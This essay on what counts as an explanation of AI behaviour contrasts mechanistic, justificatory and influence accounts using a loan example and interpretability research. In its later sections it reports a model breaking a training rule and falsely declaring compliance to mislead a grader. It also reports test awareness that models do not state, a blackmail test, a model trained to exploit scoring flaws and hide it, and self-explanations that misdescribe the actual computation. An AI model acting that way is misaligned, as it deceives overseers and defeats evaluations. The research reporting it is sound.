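# What Counts as an Explanation of an AI System's Behaviour: Mechanism, Justification or Influence

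## Three answers to the question of why a model said something

Explainable AI research aims to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. Engineers use its methods to find faults, professionals use them to decide whether to follow a system's advice, and people affected by a decision may want to know why it went against them. The field has no agreed definition of an explanation. For language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, three kinds of account are called explanations. A mechanistic explanation names the parts inside the model and the causal steps by which they produced the output. A justificatory explanation gives the reasons, evidence and rules that support the output, so that others can assess them. An influence explanation describes what effect the output had on its recipients' beliefs, choices or treatment, and how it had that effect.

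The distinction between what causes an action and what justifies it is much older than computing. Language models complicate it because they write fluent justifications for their own answers on request, and those justifications come from the same computation that needs explaining.

### What a language model computes

A language model calculates how probable each possible next word is, given the text so far. Software picks one of the more probable words, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The calculation involves two sets of numbers, weights and activations. Engineers set the weights beforehand by training, a process that repeatedly compares the model's predictions with real text and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. The weights then stay the same from one question to the next. The activations are the intermediate results of the calculation,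 and they differ for every input.

Current models mostly share a design, the transformer, whose central step Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, set out as a formula. Each word enters as a list of numbers. The model multiplies the list by three tables of weights to obtain three new lists, the word's query, key and value. It then computes

Z = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

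where Q, K and V collect the queries, keys and values of all the words and d is the length of a query. The product QKᵀ scores how well each word's query matches every word's key. Softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add up to one. Z therefore holds a new list for each word, a blend of all the value lists in proportion to those shares. The model repeats the step through many layers, with other arithmetic in between, and the last layer yields the probabilities.

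Anyone with a model's files can print every weight and activation, but the printout would not explain why the model said something. *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever, 2021) illustrates this with a story. A bank's neural network, SmartCredit, gives Lucie a credit score of 550 out of 1,000, and the bank refuses her a mortgage. When she asks where the number came from, the bank shows her a diagram of ten layers with 128 units each and about 150,000 weighted connections. It describes the training, in which programmers scored the network against the verdicts of human credit assessors in millions of old cases. It then lets her watch her file, a list of some 100,000 whole numbers, pass through the layers until the network outputs 550. Lucie points to a unit in the middle that has just produced the number 13,483 and asks what that number means. The bank replies that it means nothing by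 itself. She asks whether her score was low because of her income, her late card payments or the fans of French film she follows on Twitter. The bank can show her where each of these appears in the input, but not how the network weighed them.

Lucie can see the whole calculation, but only as arithmetic. She asked about income and late payments, and nobody has a way to translate the arithmetic into those terms, because training produced the weights by reducing error and no designer assigned them meanings. SmartCredit has 150,000 weights, while a large language model has billions. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability are trying to translate parts of such calculations by finding patterns in the activations that represent concepts.

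### One refusal, three explanations

In an invented case, a parcel courier applies to a lender for 20,000 euros to replace his van. He earns 3,200 euros a month after tax and spends 44 per cent of it repaying older debts. Under the lender's written policy, such repayments should not exceed 40 per cent of income, though a loan officer may grant exceptions. His file also shows a four-month gap between jobs two years ago. The lender runs the file through a language model, which produces a paragraph recommending refusal and citing the 40 per cent limit. The loan officer had been leaning towards approval because the courier has never missed a payment. She reads the paragraph and refuses the loan, and the courier asks why.

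An engineer could answer that the lines about the job gap triggered a pattern of activations that represents unstable employment, and that this pattern made "refuse" more probable than "approve". When she suppresses the pattern and runs the file again, the model recommends approval. If she instead lowers the debt figure to 30 per cent, it still recommends refusal.

The lender's credit manager could answer that 44 per cent is over the limit, and that in the lender's records borrowers over the limit default about twice as often as the rest.

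Someone who had watched the loan office could answer that the paragraph turned a likely approval into a refusal. It appeared on the officer's screen before she had finished the file, it expressed no doubt, and the lender requires officers to justify their decisions in writing only when they depart from the model.

All three answers are true in this invented case, and none follows from the others. The 40 per cent limit supports the refusal even though the debt figure made no difference to the model's recommendation. If the lender had no such limit and no such records, the credit manager would have no justification to offer, but the engineer's account would be unchanged. If the officer had ignored the paragraph and approved the loan, the engineer and the credit manager could still explain the recommendation, but the observer would have no effect to report. If a coin toss had selected the paragraph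 from a set of prewritten ones, the observer's account of how the paragraph changed the officer's mind could still be true, but the engineer would have no neural network to examine.

The applicant never used the model. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls people in his position indirect stakeholders, giving the example of a patient whose doctor takes clinical notes with a language model's help. The officer's position is close to that of Herbert, a personnel manager in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022), who chooses among job applicants with the help of a system's recommendation. Herbert can see the system's inputs and outputs, but not how it gets from one to the other. If it marks down April, a Black woman, because of her race or something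 correlated with it, such as her postcode, he cannot tell that from the recommendation. Baum and colleagues argue that Herbert needs an explanation of the recommendation before anyone can properly hold him responsible for following it.

### The thing to be explained

Philosophers call the thing that needs explaining the explanandum. The loan case has at least two, the paragraph the model produced and the refusal the officer issued. The engineer explained the paragraph, while the observer took the paragraph as given and explained the refusal. The credit manager defended the decision, which, strictly speaking, explains neither event. An applicant who asks "why did you turn me down?" has not specified which of these answers he wants, so a lender can give a true answer that doesn't address what he wanted to know.

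Even when the event is specified, the question may be incomplete. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed what philosophers and psychologists know about everyday explanation and concluded that people ask why one thing happened rather than another, though they often leave the alternative unsaid. The event is the fact, and the alternative is the foil. Miller's example is "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door shut, but a poor one if the foil is switching on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain that just as well.

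Contrastive questions can be about different outcomes, people or times. The courier may wonder why the lender refused him outright rather than offering a smaller loan, why a colleague on the same pay got a loan, or why the same lender approved him three years ago. His debt ratio explains the difference between him and his colleague if the colleague's ratio is 30 per cent, but not if it is also 44 per cent. A contrastive question is usually easier to answer than a request for all the causes, because the explainer needs to give only the difference between the two cases. For example, citing six legs is enough to explain why a program labelled a picture "beetle" rather than "spider".

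Not everyone accepts that every why-question has a foil. Miller reports the view of the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber that some people ask how a fact came about out of curiosity, and that only an unbroken causal chain will satisfy them. An engineer who wants to know how a model works often asks for this reason, while a rejected applicant seldom does.

"Why" can also mean either "how come?" or "what for?", a distinction Miller takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Physics explains why planets are round, but their roundness has no purpose. Ball bearings are round because a designer had a use for round ones. Both questions apply to a language model's recommendation. The activations bear on how it came about, while the purpose of recommending refusals at all, presumably to limit the lender's losses, comes from the people who installed the model.

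Miller argues that extracting a causal chain and displaying it is not enough to explain a decision, because a lay person can't be expected to interpret the chain. By that standard, the engineer would need to select and translate the findings before they explained anything to the courier. Miller also follows Biran and Cotton (2017), in *Explanation and justification in machine learning*, in separating explanation from justification. A justification shows why a decision is good and need not describe how the system reached it. On this usage, the credit manager has justified the refusal but not explained it. Cappelen and Dever use the words differently. They introduce explainable AI through Lucie's entitlement to a justifying reason, and they don't think it is good enough to reply that a reliable but incomprehensible algorithm made the decision. The label "justificatory explanation" is meant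 to leave open which use of "explanation" is better.

### Normative, motivating and explanatory reasons

The credit manager and the engineer might each claim to have given "the reason" for the recommendation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) sets out the terms philosophers of action use to distinguish such claims. A normative reason counts in favour of an action. A motivating reason is a consideration that someone acts on. An explanatory reason explains the action, whether or not it favoured the action or motivated the agent.

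The entry's examples show how these can differ. The fact that a tax on sugary drinks will reduce child obesity is a normative reason for a finance minister to introduce one, and it may also be what motivates her. A corrupt minister might introduce the same tax because her husband sells low-sugar drinks, which motivates her but does not count in favour of the tax. Othello's motivating reason for killing Desdemona is that she has been unfaithful. This is false, but the fact that he believed it explains why he killed her.

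In the loan office, the debt ratio is a normative reason for refusal. The officer's motivating reason may simply have been that the model recommended it. Her need to clear forty files before evening could help explain why she did not argue, though she would never give it as a reason for turning anyone down.

It is harder to say whether the model has motivating reasons. Cappelen and Dever ask which kind of reason explainable AI should look for, but they don't settle the question. In *The Reasons of AI Systems*, Schmidt, Baum and colleagues start from the premise that people use AI systems because they work so well, and argue that it can be fitting to explain a system's outputs by its own practical reasons. Much can be explained without settling this. An operative reason is one that made a difference to the output, rather than one that merely supports it, and this definition applies whether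 or not the model is an agent. In the loan case, the operative reason was the job gap, not the debt ratio cited in the model's paragraph.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

The paragraph in the loan case would convince most readers, but it misreports what produced the recommendation. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the process behind a model's prediction, from plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. A text generator trained on explanations written by people will learn to produce plausible ones, but this training doesn't guarantee that they are faithful. Soundness is separate from both properties. The 40 per cent limit is a sound reason for refusal whether or not it convinces the courier or influenced the model's recommendation.

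Jacovi and Goldberg say that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. They imagine a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) makes the same point with a doctor who accepts an unfaithful explanation without checking it and chooses the wrong treatment. It also criticises research on language models for focusing too much on plausibility. Maes and colleagues consider explanations written by language models misleading when they are both inaccurate and persuasive.

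Researchers disagree about how much weight persuasion deserves. Miller allows that a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes serve better than the true cause if the aim is to win a person's trust. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats plausibility as an incentive of the explainer rather than a property of the explanation, and calls its pursuit an ethical issue. The courier has good reason to prefer the stricter view, because a convincing paragraph about his debts could lead him to pay them down when, on the engineer's evidence, the model would still recommend refusal.

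Nobody can judge an explanation's faithfulness by whether it seems sensible. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that a person who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Showing that users make better decisions with the explanation is not enough either. They describe a fictional tool that highlights words in a text as the supposed reasons for a model's answer. The tool highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would perform better, even though every highlight gives a false account of the model.

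They also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree. An explanation short enough to be useful leaves something out, so it will diverge from the model's actual process for some inputs, and a critic can always find a counterexample. The useful question is how faithful an explanation is for a given model, task and range of inputs.

### Two senses of "influence"

The literature uses "influence" for effects that run in opposite directions. In research on models' internal workings, it usually means the effect of training data or inputs on an output. Jacovi and Goldberg use it this way when they describe tests that delete the supposedly important parts of an input and measure how much the model is "influenced" by the deletion. Elsewhere it means the effect of an output on people. Petrocchi, Tiribelli and colleagues mean this when they complain in *Beyond Technical Transparency*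 that current methods rarely show users what kind of influence they are under.

The two kinds of influence can occur together. Petrocchi and colleagues would attach notes to a model's answers, including one on how the wording of the user's question shaped the answer. This note describes an input's influence on the model, but they want it because it may help the user avoid being swayed by the output. Such a note could be accurate without covering whether the user changed her mind.

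An influence explanation covers only the effect of outputs on people. The job gap's effect on the recommendation is part of the engineer's account, and a researcher can test it by editing the courier's file and running the model again. To test the recommendation's effect on the refusal, the researcher would leave the file unchanged, show the paragraph to some loan officers but not others, and compare how many in each group refuse the loan.

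## The case for explaining the computation inside the model

The engineer in the loan case explained the recommendation by naming a pattern inside the model and showing that the recommendation changed when she suppressed the pattern. Many interpretability researchers and some philosophers of science think that any explanation of an output must describe the model's internals in this way, identifying the parts that produced the output, what each part did and how the parts worked together.

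### Explaining why by explaining how

The view has its roots in the life sciences. A physiologist explains how the heart pumps blood by describing what its chambers, valves and muscles each do in turn, which is different from saying that the heart's purpose is to pump blood. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) draws on the "new mechanists", philosophers who study explanations of this type. According to three of them, Machamer, Darden and Craver, a mechanism consists of entities, which are parts with properties such as location and structure, and activities, which are the changes those parts bring about. The arrangement of the parts determines what they jointly produce, and a full description follows the process from its starting conditions to its end conditions. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) uses a similar definition from Bechtel and Abrahamsen,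 who called the approach "explaining why by explaining how". In their definition, a mechanism performs its function through its parts, their operations and their organisation.

Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that researchers should study complex neural networks much as biologists study organisms, because no designer decided what each part does. They recommend three activities from the life sciences. Decomposition breaks a capacity into simpler ones, localisation finds the part that performs each one, and recomposition rebuilds the capacity from the parts to check the explanation.

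Their main example is an image classifier called InceptionV1, in which Chris Olah and colleagues found a group of neurons that detect curves. The researchers traced the neurons' connections back to the input and found that early neurons detect simple edge-like patterns, which later neurons combine into lines and then into curves. About 50,000 weights carry out this procedure, which can be described in a few sentences. To check whether the neurons were responding to curves in general rather than to particular curved objects, the researchers tested them on artificial images and found that they still responded when the colour and filling of the shapes varied. One of the researchers then set the weights of a new network by hand to follow the same steps, and it responded to images in much the same way as the original.

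Some mechanists would object that a neural network is not a mechanism. Craver requires an explanation to specify every causally relevant part, but a mathematical description of a network leaves out the chips that run it. Rabiza replies that such a description can still serve as a "mechanism sketch", which omits physical detail on purpose. The same computation can run on different hardware, and an engineer who wants to know why the model recommended refusal rarely needs to know which chip ran it.

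### What counts as a mechanistic explanation

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) require an explanation to be model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A model-level explanation covers only the neural network. The software that picks the words, supplies instructions or connects the network to other tools is part of the wider system. In the loan case, a model-level explanation covers why "refuse" was probable, but not how the lender's software assembled the file or what the officer did with the paragraph. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that the field came to focus on models for historical reasons, and they accept that this focus limits the field. People deal with whole systems, and a system of interacting models may behave in ways that studying a single model would not explain.

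An "ontic" explanation mentions only things that are real. If someone says that the aether pushed a bottle, which pushed a pen off a desk, the explanation goes step by step but isn't ontic, because the aether doesn't exist. Similarly, a pattern in a language model labelled "unstable employment" may not represent unstable employment. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three tests for this from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. The pattern must carry information about the property, the model must use that information, and altering the pattern must be able to make the model misrepresent the property. The engineer would check, over many files, that the pattern is strong when there is a job gap and weak when there is none. She would suppress the pattern to see whether the model uses it. She could then copy the pattern into the model while it processes the file of someone who has never been out of work,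 and see whether the model treats that person as having a gap.

A causal-mechanistic explanation describes an unbroken chain from cause to effect. Correlations and general laws don't qualify. Ice cream sales are higher on days with more shark attacks, but neither causes the other. "Metals expand when heated" applies to a hot metal rod but leaves out the mechanism, which is that the rod's atoms vibrate more vigorously and move further apart. Few results in the field give a complete chain. The grading scheme in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), allows for this by giving partial credit to methods that explain part of a network and could contribute to an end-to-end explanation.

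Finally, an explanation is falsifiable if some experimental result would show it to be wrong. For example, "Suppressing this pattern will change the recommendation to approval" would be wrong if the recommendation did not change, whereas "The model weighed up the applicant's overall profile" is compatible with almost any result.

These conditions require more than a correct prediction of the model's outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps also match. Two people can get the same answer to a sum by different methods, so a description of one person's method may predict the other's answers without describing how the other gets them. How closely the steps must match depends on what the explanation is for. An engineer who wants to steer a model roughly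 can tolerate more error than one who has to guarantee that it is safe.

### Building the explanation

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has published a method for tracing such steps in language models. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) begins by looking for parts with recognisable jobs. A model's artificial neurons are small units that add up their inputs and pass on a result, but the researchers found that a neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. They therefore train a second network to imitate the original model's blocks of neurons. Training penalises this network for departing from the blocks' outputs and for having many units active at once. The second penalty encourages each unit to specialise, and these specialised units are the features. The largest such network for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024, had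 30 million features, with an average of 235 active at a time. Researchers label a feature by reading the passages of text that activate it most strongly.

The next stage is to trace the links between features for one particular prompt. The contribution of an earlier feature s to a later feature t is

A = a × w

where a is the activation of s and w is the strength of the connection from s to t on that prompt. The sum of all the contributions to t is the input that determines whether t becomes active. Drawing the features as points and the contributions as arrows gives an attribution graph, which runs from the words of the prompt to the output. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the features and arrows that matter least. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and loses about a fifth of the behaviour explained. Researchers then group features with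 similar roles by hand. The graph includes error terms wherever the imitation fails. It also takes the model's attention scores as given, so it can show that information moved from one word to another but not why.

A graph is only a hypothesis about the original model, because the imitation may reach the same output by a different route. To test it, the researchers return to the original model, change the activation of a feature and run the calculation again. The effect of this intervention is the difference between two outputs:

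Δ = P(y | x, f set to f′) − P(y | x)

Here x is the input, y is the output of interest, f is the feature's normal activation and f′ is the value the researcher gives it. If the probability of "refuse" for the courier's file is 0.90 and falls to 0.20 when the engineer suppresses the job-gap pattern, Δ is −0.70. The same subtraction works for a change to the input. If lowering the debt figure to 30 per cent moves the probability only from 0.90 to 0.88, the difference is −0.02, and the debts had little effect on the recommendation.

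The last stage is to compare the result with the predictions drawn from the graph, including those about what would stay the same. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a sentence to complete about the capital of the state containing Dallas. It answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce the answer. Suppressing the Dallas features should therefore weaken the Texas features and leave those for naming a capital largely unaffected, and it did. The researchers then replaced the Texas features with California ones, which they had found using a similar sentence about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin, there would have been no Texas step to replace. The graph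 did, however, also show a direct route from Dallas to Austin operating alongside the two-step one.

The graphs do not always predict so well. Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence of one feature on another in the graph with the measured effect of removing the first feature from the original model. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical. When they made the same change in the imitation and in the original, the effects were similar one layer later but grew more different over the following layers. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples come from the successes.

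### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

One of those successes concerns how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Children learn to add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5, carry the 1 and then add the tens. Ameisen and colleagues found that the model gets the right answer, 95, by a different method.

Researchers gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and recorded when each feature was active. Some features responded to the last digit of a number and others to its approximate size. In the graph for 36 + 59, these fed into two parallel paths. On the approximate path, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activated a feature for a sum near 92. On the exact path, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activated a feature for a sum ending in 5. The two paths then combined to give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

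The exact path depends on what the researchers call a lookup-table feature, which is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. It works like an entry in a memorised addition table. The model needs such entries because a unit cannot recognise a sum in a single step. A unit adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total is high enough. If it was active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it would also have to be active for at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because those two sums contain the same four numbers, but neither equals 5. An intermediate layer of features for particular combinations avoids this error.

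The researchers tested the graph by reversing the activations of particular features, and the results support it because each path could be weakened while the other stayed mostly intact. Reversing the features for the final 6 in 36 weakened the last-digit path, left the approximate path mostly intact and changed the output from 95 to 98. Suppressing the features for the approximate size of the numbers weakened the approximate path and left the last-digit path alone. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact digits. The 8 in 98 is the last digit of 9 + 9, as if the model had replaced the missing 6 with a second 9, but suppressing the final 9 produced 91, when 6 + 6 would have given 92.

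Lindsey and colleagues found that the same lookup-table feature was also active in text that contains no sums. For example, it was active just before the year of publication in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year, 1995, and the last digits of the numbers being added are again 6 and 9. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model's predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected from the explanation they had worked out on one sum.

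They also asked the model how it had got 95, and it replied that it had added the ones, "carried the 1" and then added the tens. The researchers traced the graph for this longer conversation too, and found that 95 came from the same features as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating the explanations in its training text, most of which presumably describe the school method, and separately learned to add through whatever adjustments to its weights reduced its errors.

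The model's reply is a good justification, since anyone who follows the steps can confirm that the answer is 95. It is also behaviourally faithful in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's sense, because the school method and the model give the same answer. But the model didn't use the steps it described, and nobody could have discovered that from the text. One sum can't show how often a model's stated method differs from its real one, but other researchers have tested this with larger experiments.

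### Turning activations into sentences

An attribution graph takes training and patience to read. In May 2026 Anthropic published a method that describes activations in ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two additional language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives the activations from one layer at one word and writes a short description of them. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to work out the original numbers. Training adjusts both to reduce the average of

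‖h − R(V(h))‖²

where h is the list of activations, V(h) is the verbaliser's description and R(V(h)) is the reconstructor's attempt to recover the list. The expression measures the squared distance between the two lists. If the reconstructor gets close, the description must have contained much of the information in the activations. The researchers score the result on a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activations and 1 is perfect. Their systems reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

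This objective doesn't require the description to be true or even readable, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both on summaries written by another model. When they skipped this step in early experiments, some runs produced garbled text even as the score improved. They also checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the finished descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructor did almost as well with the altered versions, which suggests that it relied on their ordinary meaning.

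Even so, the descriptions contain false statements. The verbaliser sometimes "quotes" phrases that appear nowhere in the input. Given a passage about Korean historical records, it named a particular chronicle that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked many such claims and found that those about the general theme were true more often than those about specific details, and that claims repeated over several neighbouring words were more reliable than isolated ones. Deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual errors. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training, even as the reconstruction score improved.

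These checks all test claims about the input, which anyone can verify by reading it. The claims that matter for explanation are about what the model was computing, and there is no text to check those against. The researchers also describe the verbaliser as a black box. They can't tell which part of the activations led to a given statement, and the verbaliser might draw conclusions that the activations don't contain. By Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition, such a description is not a mechanistic explanation, because it states what is present at one point without tracing how one step leads to the next.

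Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the descriptions mainly to suggest hypotheses, which they test by other means. In one case, they asked Claude Opus 4.6 to do some arithmetic with a software tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool and then relied on its own result. An attribution graph supported this. Features for a number ending in 91 were already active at the original question, and they had more effect on the final answer than the feature for the 92 in the tool's output.

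### Prediction, repair and what a model leaves out

The main practical argument for looking inside a model is that nobody can test it on every possible input. Kästner and Crook illustrate this with CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it, a weakness that ordinary reliability tests had not revealed. A conventional explanation tool could have highlighted the label as the important part of the image, but not shown why it outweighed the apple. Researchers who looked inside CLIP found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to the written word for it, which let them predict that other labels on other objects would cause the same mistake. Kästner and Crook ask the reader to imagine a similar weakness in an airport weapons scanner.

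Kästner and Crook say that most explanation methods follow a divide-and-conquer strategy, in which each answer explains one output to one person. The courier, for example, might learn that a shorter job gap would have led to approval. They think such answers are useful and do not want to abolish the methods that produce them, but no number of these answers adds up to an account of how the system works as a whole.

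Knowing the mechanism can also help engineers repair a fault. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English questions in Russian or another language. It answered one question that mentioned vodka in Russian, and still did so when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "vodka" to "champagne". The descriptions of its activations referred to Russian well before that word appeared, and suggested that the model was treating small cues as evidence that the user was not a native English speaker. The researchers could not have worked out what to look for from the Russian replies alone, but the descriptions led them to suspect faulty training data. They found examples in which the question had been translated into English but the answer had not.

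The third argument is that a model can compute things it does not write down. One of Claude Mythos Preview's training tasks prohibited macros, a type of programming shortcut. The model used one anyway and added a line to its script declaring that it had not. It did not explain the line in its written output, but descriptions of its activations referred to misleading the grader.

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had the opportunity to blackmail an engineer who was about to shut it down. It declined, and in one transcript its written reasoning mentioned no suspicion of a test, but a description of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of test awareness in 16 per cent of transcripts from a test of destructive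 behaviour while coding, although the model never mentioned that awareness in those transcripts. The figure was 26 per cent on a well-known set of programming problems and below 1 per cent in real conversations.

Nobody can observe directly whether a model has recognised a test, so the researchers checked whether their measurement changed as expected. It fell or stayed the same when they rewrote the test questions to look more realistic. It rose when they strengthened the model's internal representation of being tested, and fell when they weakened it. These results support comparisons between tests. The percentages themselves are less meaningful, because the researchers counted a transcript as showing awareness if any of 50 sampled words produced a suspicious description. On the blackmail test, the method even gave a lower rate of awareness than the model's written reasoning did.

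A separate experiment tested whether the descriptions help an auditor who does not know what to look for. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known flaws in the program that scores a model's answers during training, and to conceal this. The training produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. An AI agent then tried to find their common cause. Without access to the training data, it succeeded between 12 and 15 per cent of the time with the descriptions. Without the descriptions, it succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The descriptions clearly helped, but the auditor was still unreliable. They gave no advantage when the auditor could search the early training documents, where the flaws were written down.

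Kästner and Crook concede that work of this kind takes more resources than other explanation methods and may be worthwhile only where the stakes are high. They are less worried by the size of modern models. Researchers don't have to examine billions of weights one at a time, because the same patterns recur throughout a network and a fairly abstract description is often enough. They also expect some findings to carry over from one model to another. Researchers dispute whether a computation has only one correct mechanistic explanation, and whether the explanations found so far are useful enough to justify the resources spent on them.

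A more basic objection is that models may rely on concepts that people don't have. Kästner and Crook see little reason to think such concepts would be beyond human understanding, since biologists have repeatedly invented new concepts to describe unfamiliar systems. Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more guarded. They call the assumption that people can understand what matters in a model's behaviour the "Principle of Explanatory Optimism" and present it as a conjecture for others to prove or refute. If it is false, an engineer might find the pattern that led to the courier's refusal, measure its effect exactly, and still be unable to tell him what it represents.

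## The case for explaining the reasons that support an output

Suppose the engineer could name the pattern behind the recommendation and had measured its effect exactly. The courier would then know that a four-month gap between jobs had moved the model towards "refuse". He still wouldn't know whether such a short, old gap is a good reason to refuse anyone a loan, and he couldn't find out by having her measure more inside the model. On the justificatory view, people who make a claim about him or decide something against him owe him reasons that he can weigh and, if they are bad, reject, and measurements of the model's activations don't provide such reasons.

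Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, applies this view to credit scoring. Standard explanation tools can show an applicant that his age of 55 contributed 40 per cent towards the rejection, or that the lender would have approved him at 50 or younger. Both findings may be accurate, but he still would not know whether a lender is allowed to count his age against him. Górski accepts that such a finding could help him in court, though it would support a complaint only if a rule prohibited counting age. Górski also objects more broadly that technical explanations often obscure the grounds of a decision with detail, so that lenders formally comply with transparency rules while applicants learn nothing useful.

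Górski borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, which is how someone arrived at a conclusion, and the context of justification, which is what supports it. For example, a judge may reach a verdict on a hunch, but an appeal court examines the published reasons.

### The parts of a justification

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin divided an argument into six parts. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) compares these parts with the questions that a record of a decision should answer. The claim is the conclusion, and the data are the facts offered for it. The warrant is the rule that allows the step from data to claim, and the backing supports that rule. The qualifier states how firmly the conclusion holds, and a rebuttal is a condition under which it would not.

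| Part | In the loan case | What the courier could dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The lender should refuse the loan. | A smaller loan would meet the same concern. |
| Data | He spends 44 per cent of his income repaying older debts. | The figure includes a debt he has cleared. |
| Warrant | Such repayments should not exceed 40 per cent of income. | The limit makes little sense for a van he needs in order to earn. |
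| Backing | Borrowers over the limit default about twice as often as the rest. | The records may include few borrowers with a spotless payment history. |
| Qualifier | Refusal is the normal outcome. | The model's paragraph expressed no doubt. |
| Rebuttal | A loan officer may grant exceptions. | He has never missed a payment, so he deserves one. |

A challenge to the data would be the quickest to settle. The courier earns 3,200 euros a month, and his file lists monthly repayments of 1,408 euros against a limit of 1,280. If that total still includes a 150-euro repayment he has finished paying, the true figure is 1,258 euros, or 39 per cent of his income, and the reason for refusal no longer holds. If the figures are right, his best challenge is to ask for an exception. The model's paragraph cites only the debt figure and the limit, so he would not learn from it that exceptions exist.

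*Record Sufficiency* points out that nobody can contest a rule or an input that the organisation never recorded. Many public authorities must give reasons so that people can contest their decisions. *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* (2025) describes a "principle of motivation", under which an authority states the legal grounds for its decision and how the facts bear on them, so that the citizen can understand and challenge the decision.

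Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask what evidence should make a lender reverse a decision by its own standards. They name three kinds, each of which challenges a different part of the argument. The first shows that the data about the applicant are wrong. The second is neglected evidence that would outweigh the rest, such as the courier's payment record, and so rebut the case for refusal. The third is "predictive multiplicity", where equally well-supported models disagree about the same person. If the lender could just as reasonably have chosen a model that approves the courier, the step from his data to a refusal looks arbitrary.

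They argue that common explanation tools rarely produce evidence this strong. For example, a tool might show that an applicant would have had a better chance of approval if she had asked for a larger loan. She would be right to find this odd, and it suggests that the model is wrong about applicants like her. But the model may be wrong about the larger loan and still be right about her actual application. The lender would have reason to check the model, but not yet to reverse the refusal.

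### Where the content of a reason comes from

Cappelen and Dever, who invented the story of Lucie and SmartCredit, have a more fundamental argument against looking for reasons inside a model. A reason has content, meaning it is about something, such as debts or late payments. They are externalists, who hold that what a word or thought is about depends partly on things outside the speaker or thinker. If two people have the same internal organisation but one grows up around water and the other around a different clear liquid, each has beliefs about their own liquid, and examining their brains would not reveal the difference. Cappelen and Dever compare looking for content in a network's calculations to looking for a banknote's value in its threads, when that value comes from how people use the note.

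On their account, SmartCredit's output means "high risk" because its programmers trained it to match old cases labelled as high or low risk. The same starting network could have become a program for guessing people's political affiliation if it had been trained on other labels. They admit that the details are unsettled. If the programmers wrongly labelled three people as high risk, training might have tied the output to being high risk, or to being either high risk or one of those three people.

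Cappelen and Dever conclude that nobody can discover a system's reasons by studying its computation alone. They add that people have always explained and justified their actions without knowing anything about their own neurons. Giving reasons therefore does not require knowledge of the internal computation, and they find it "exceedingly tempting" to conclude that such knowledge is irrelevant too.

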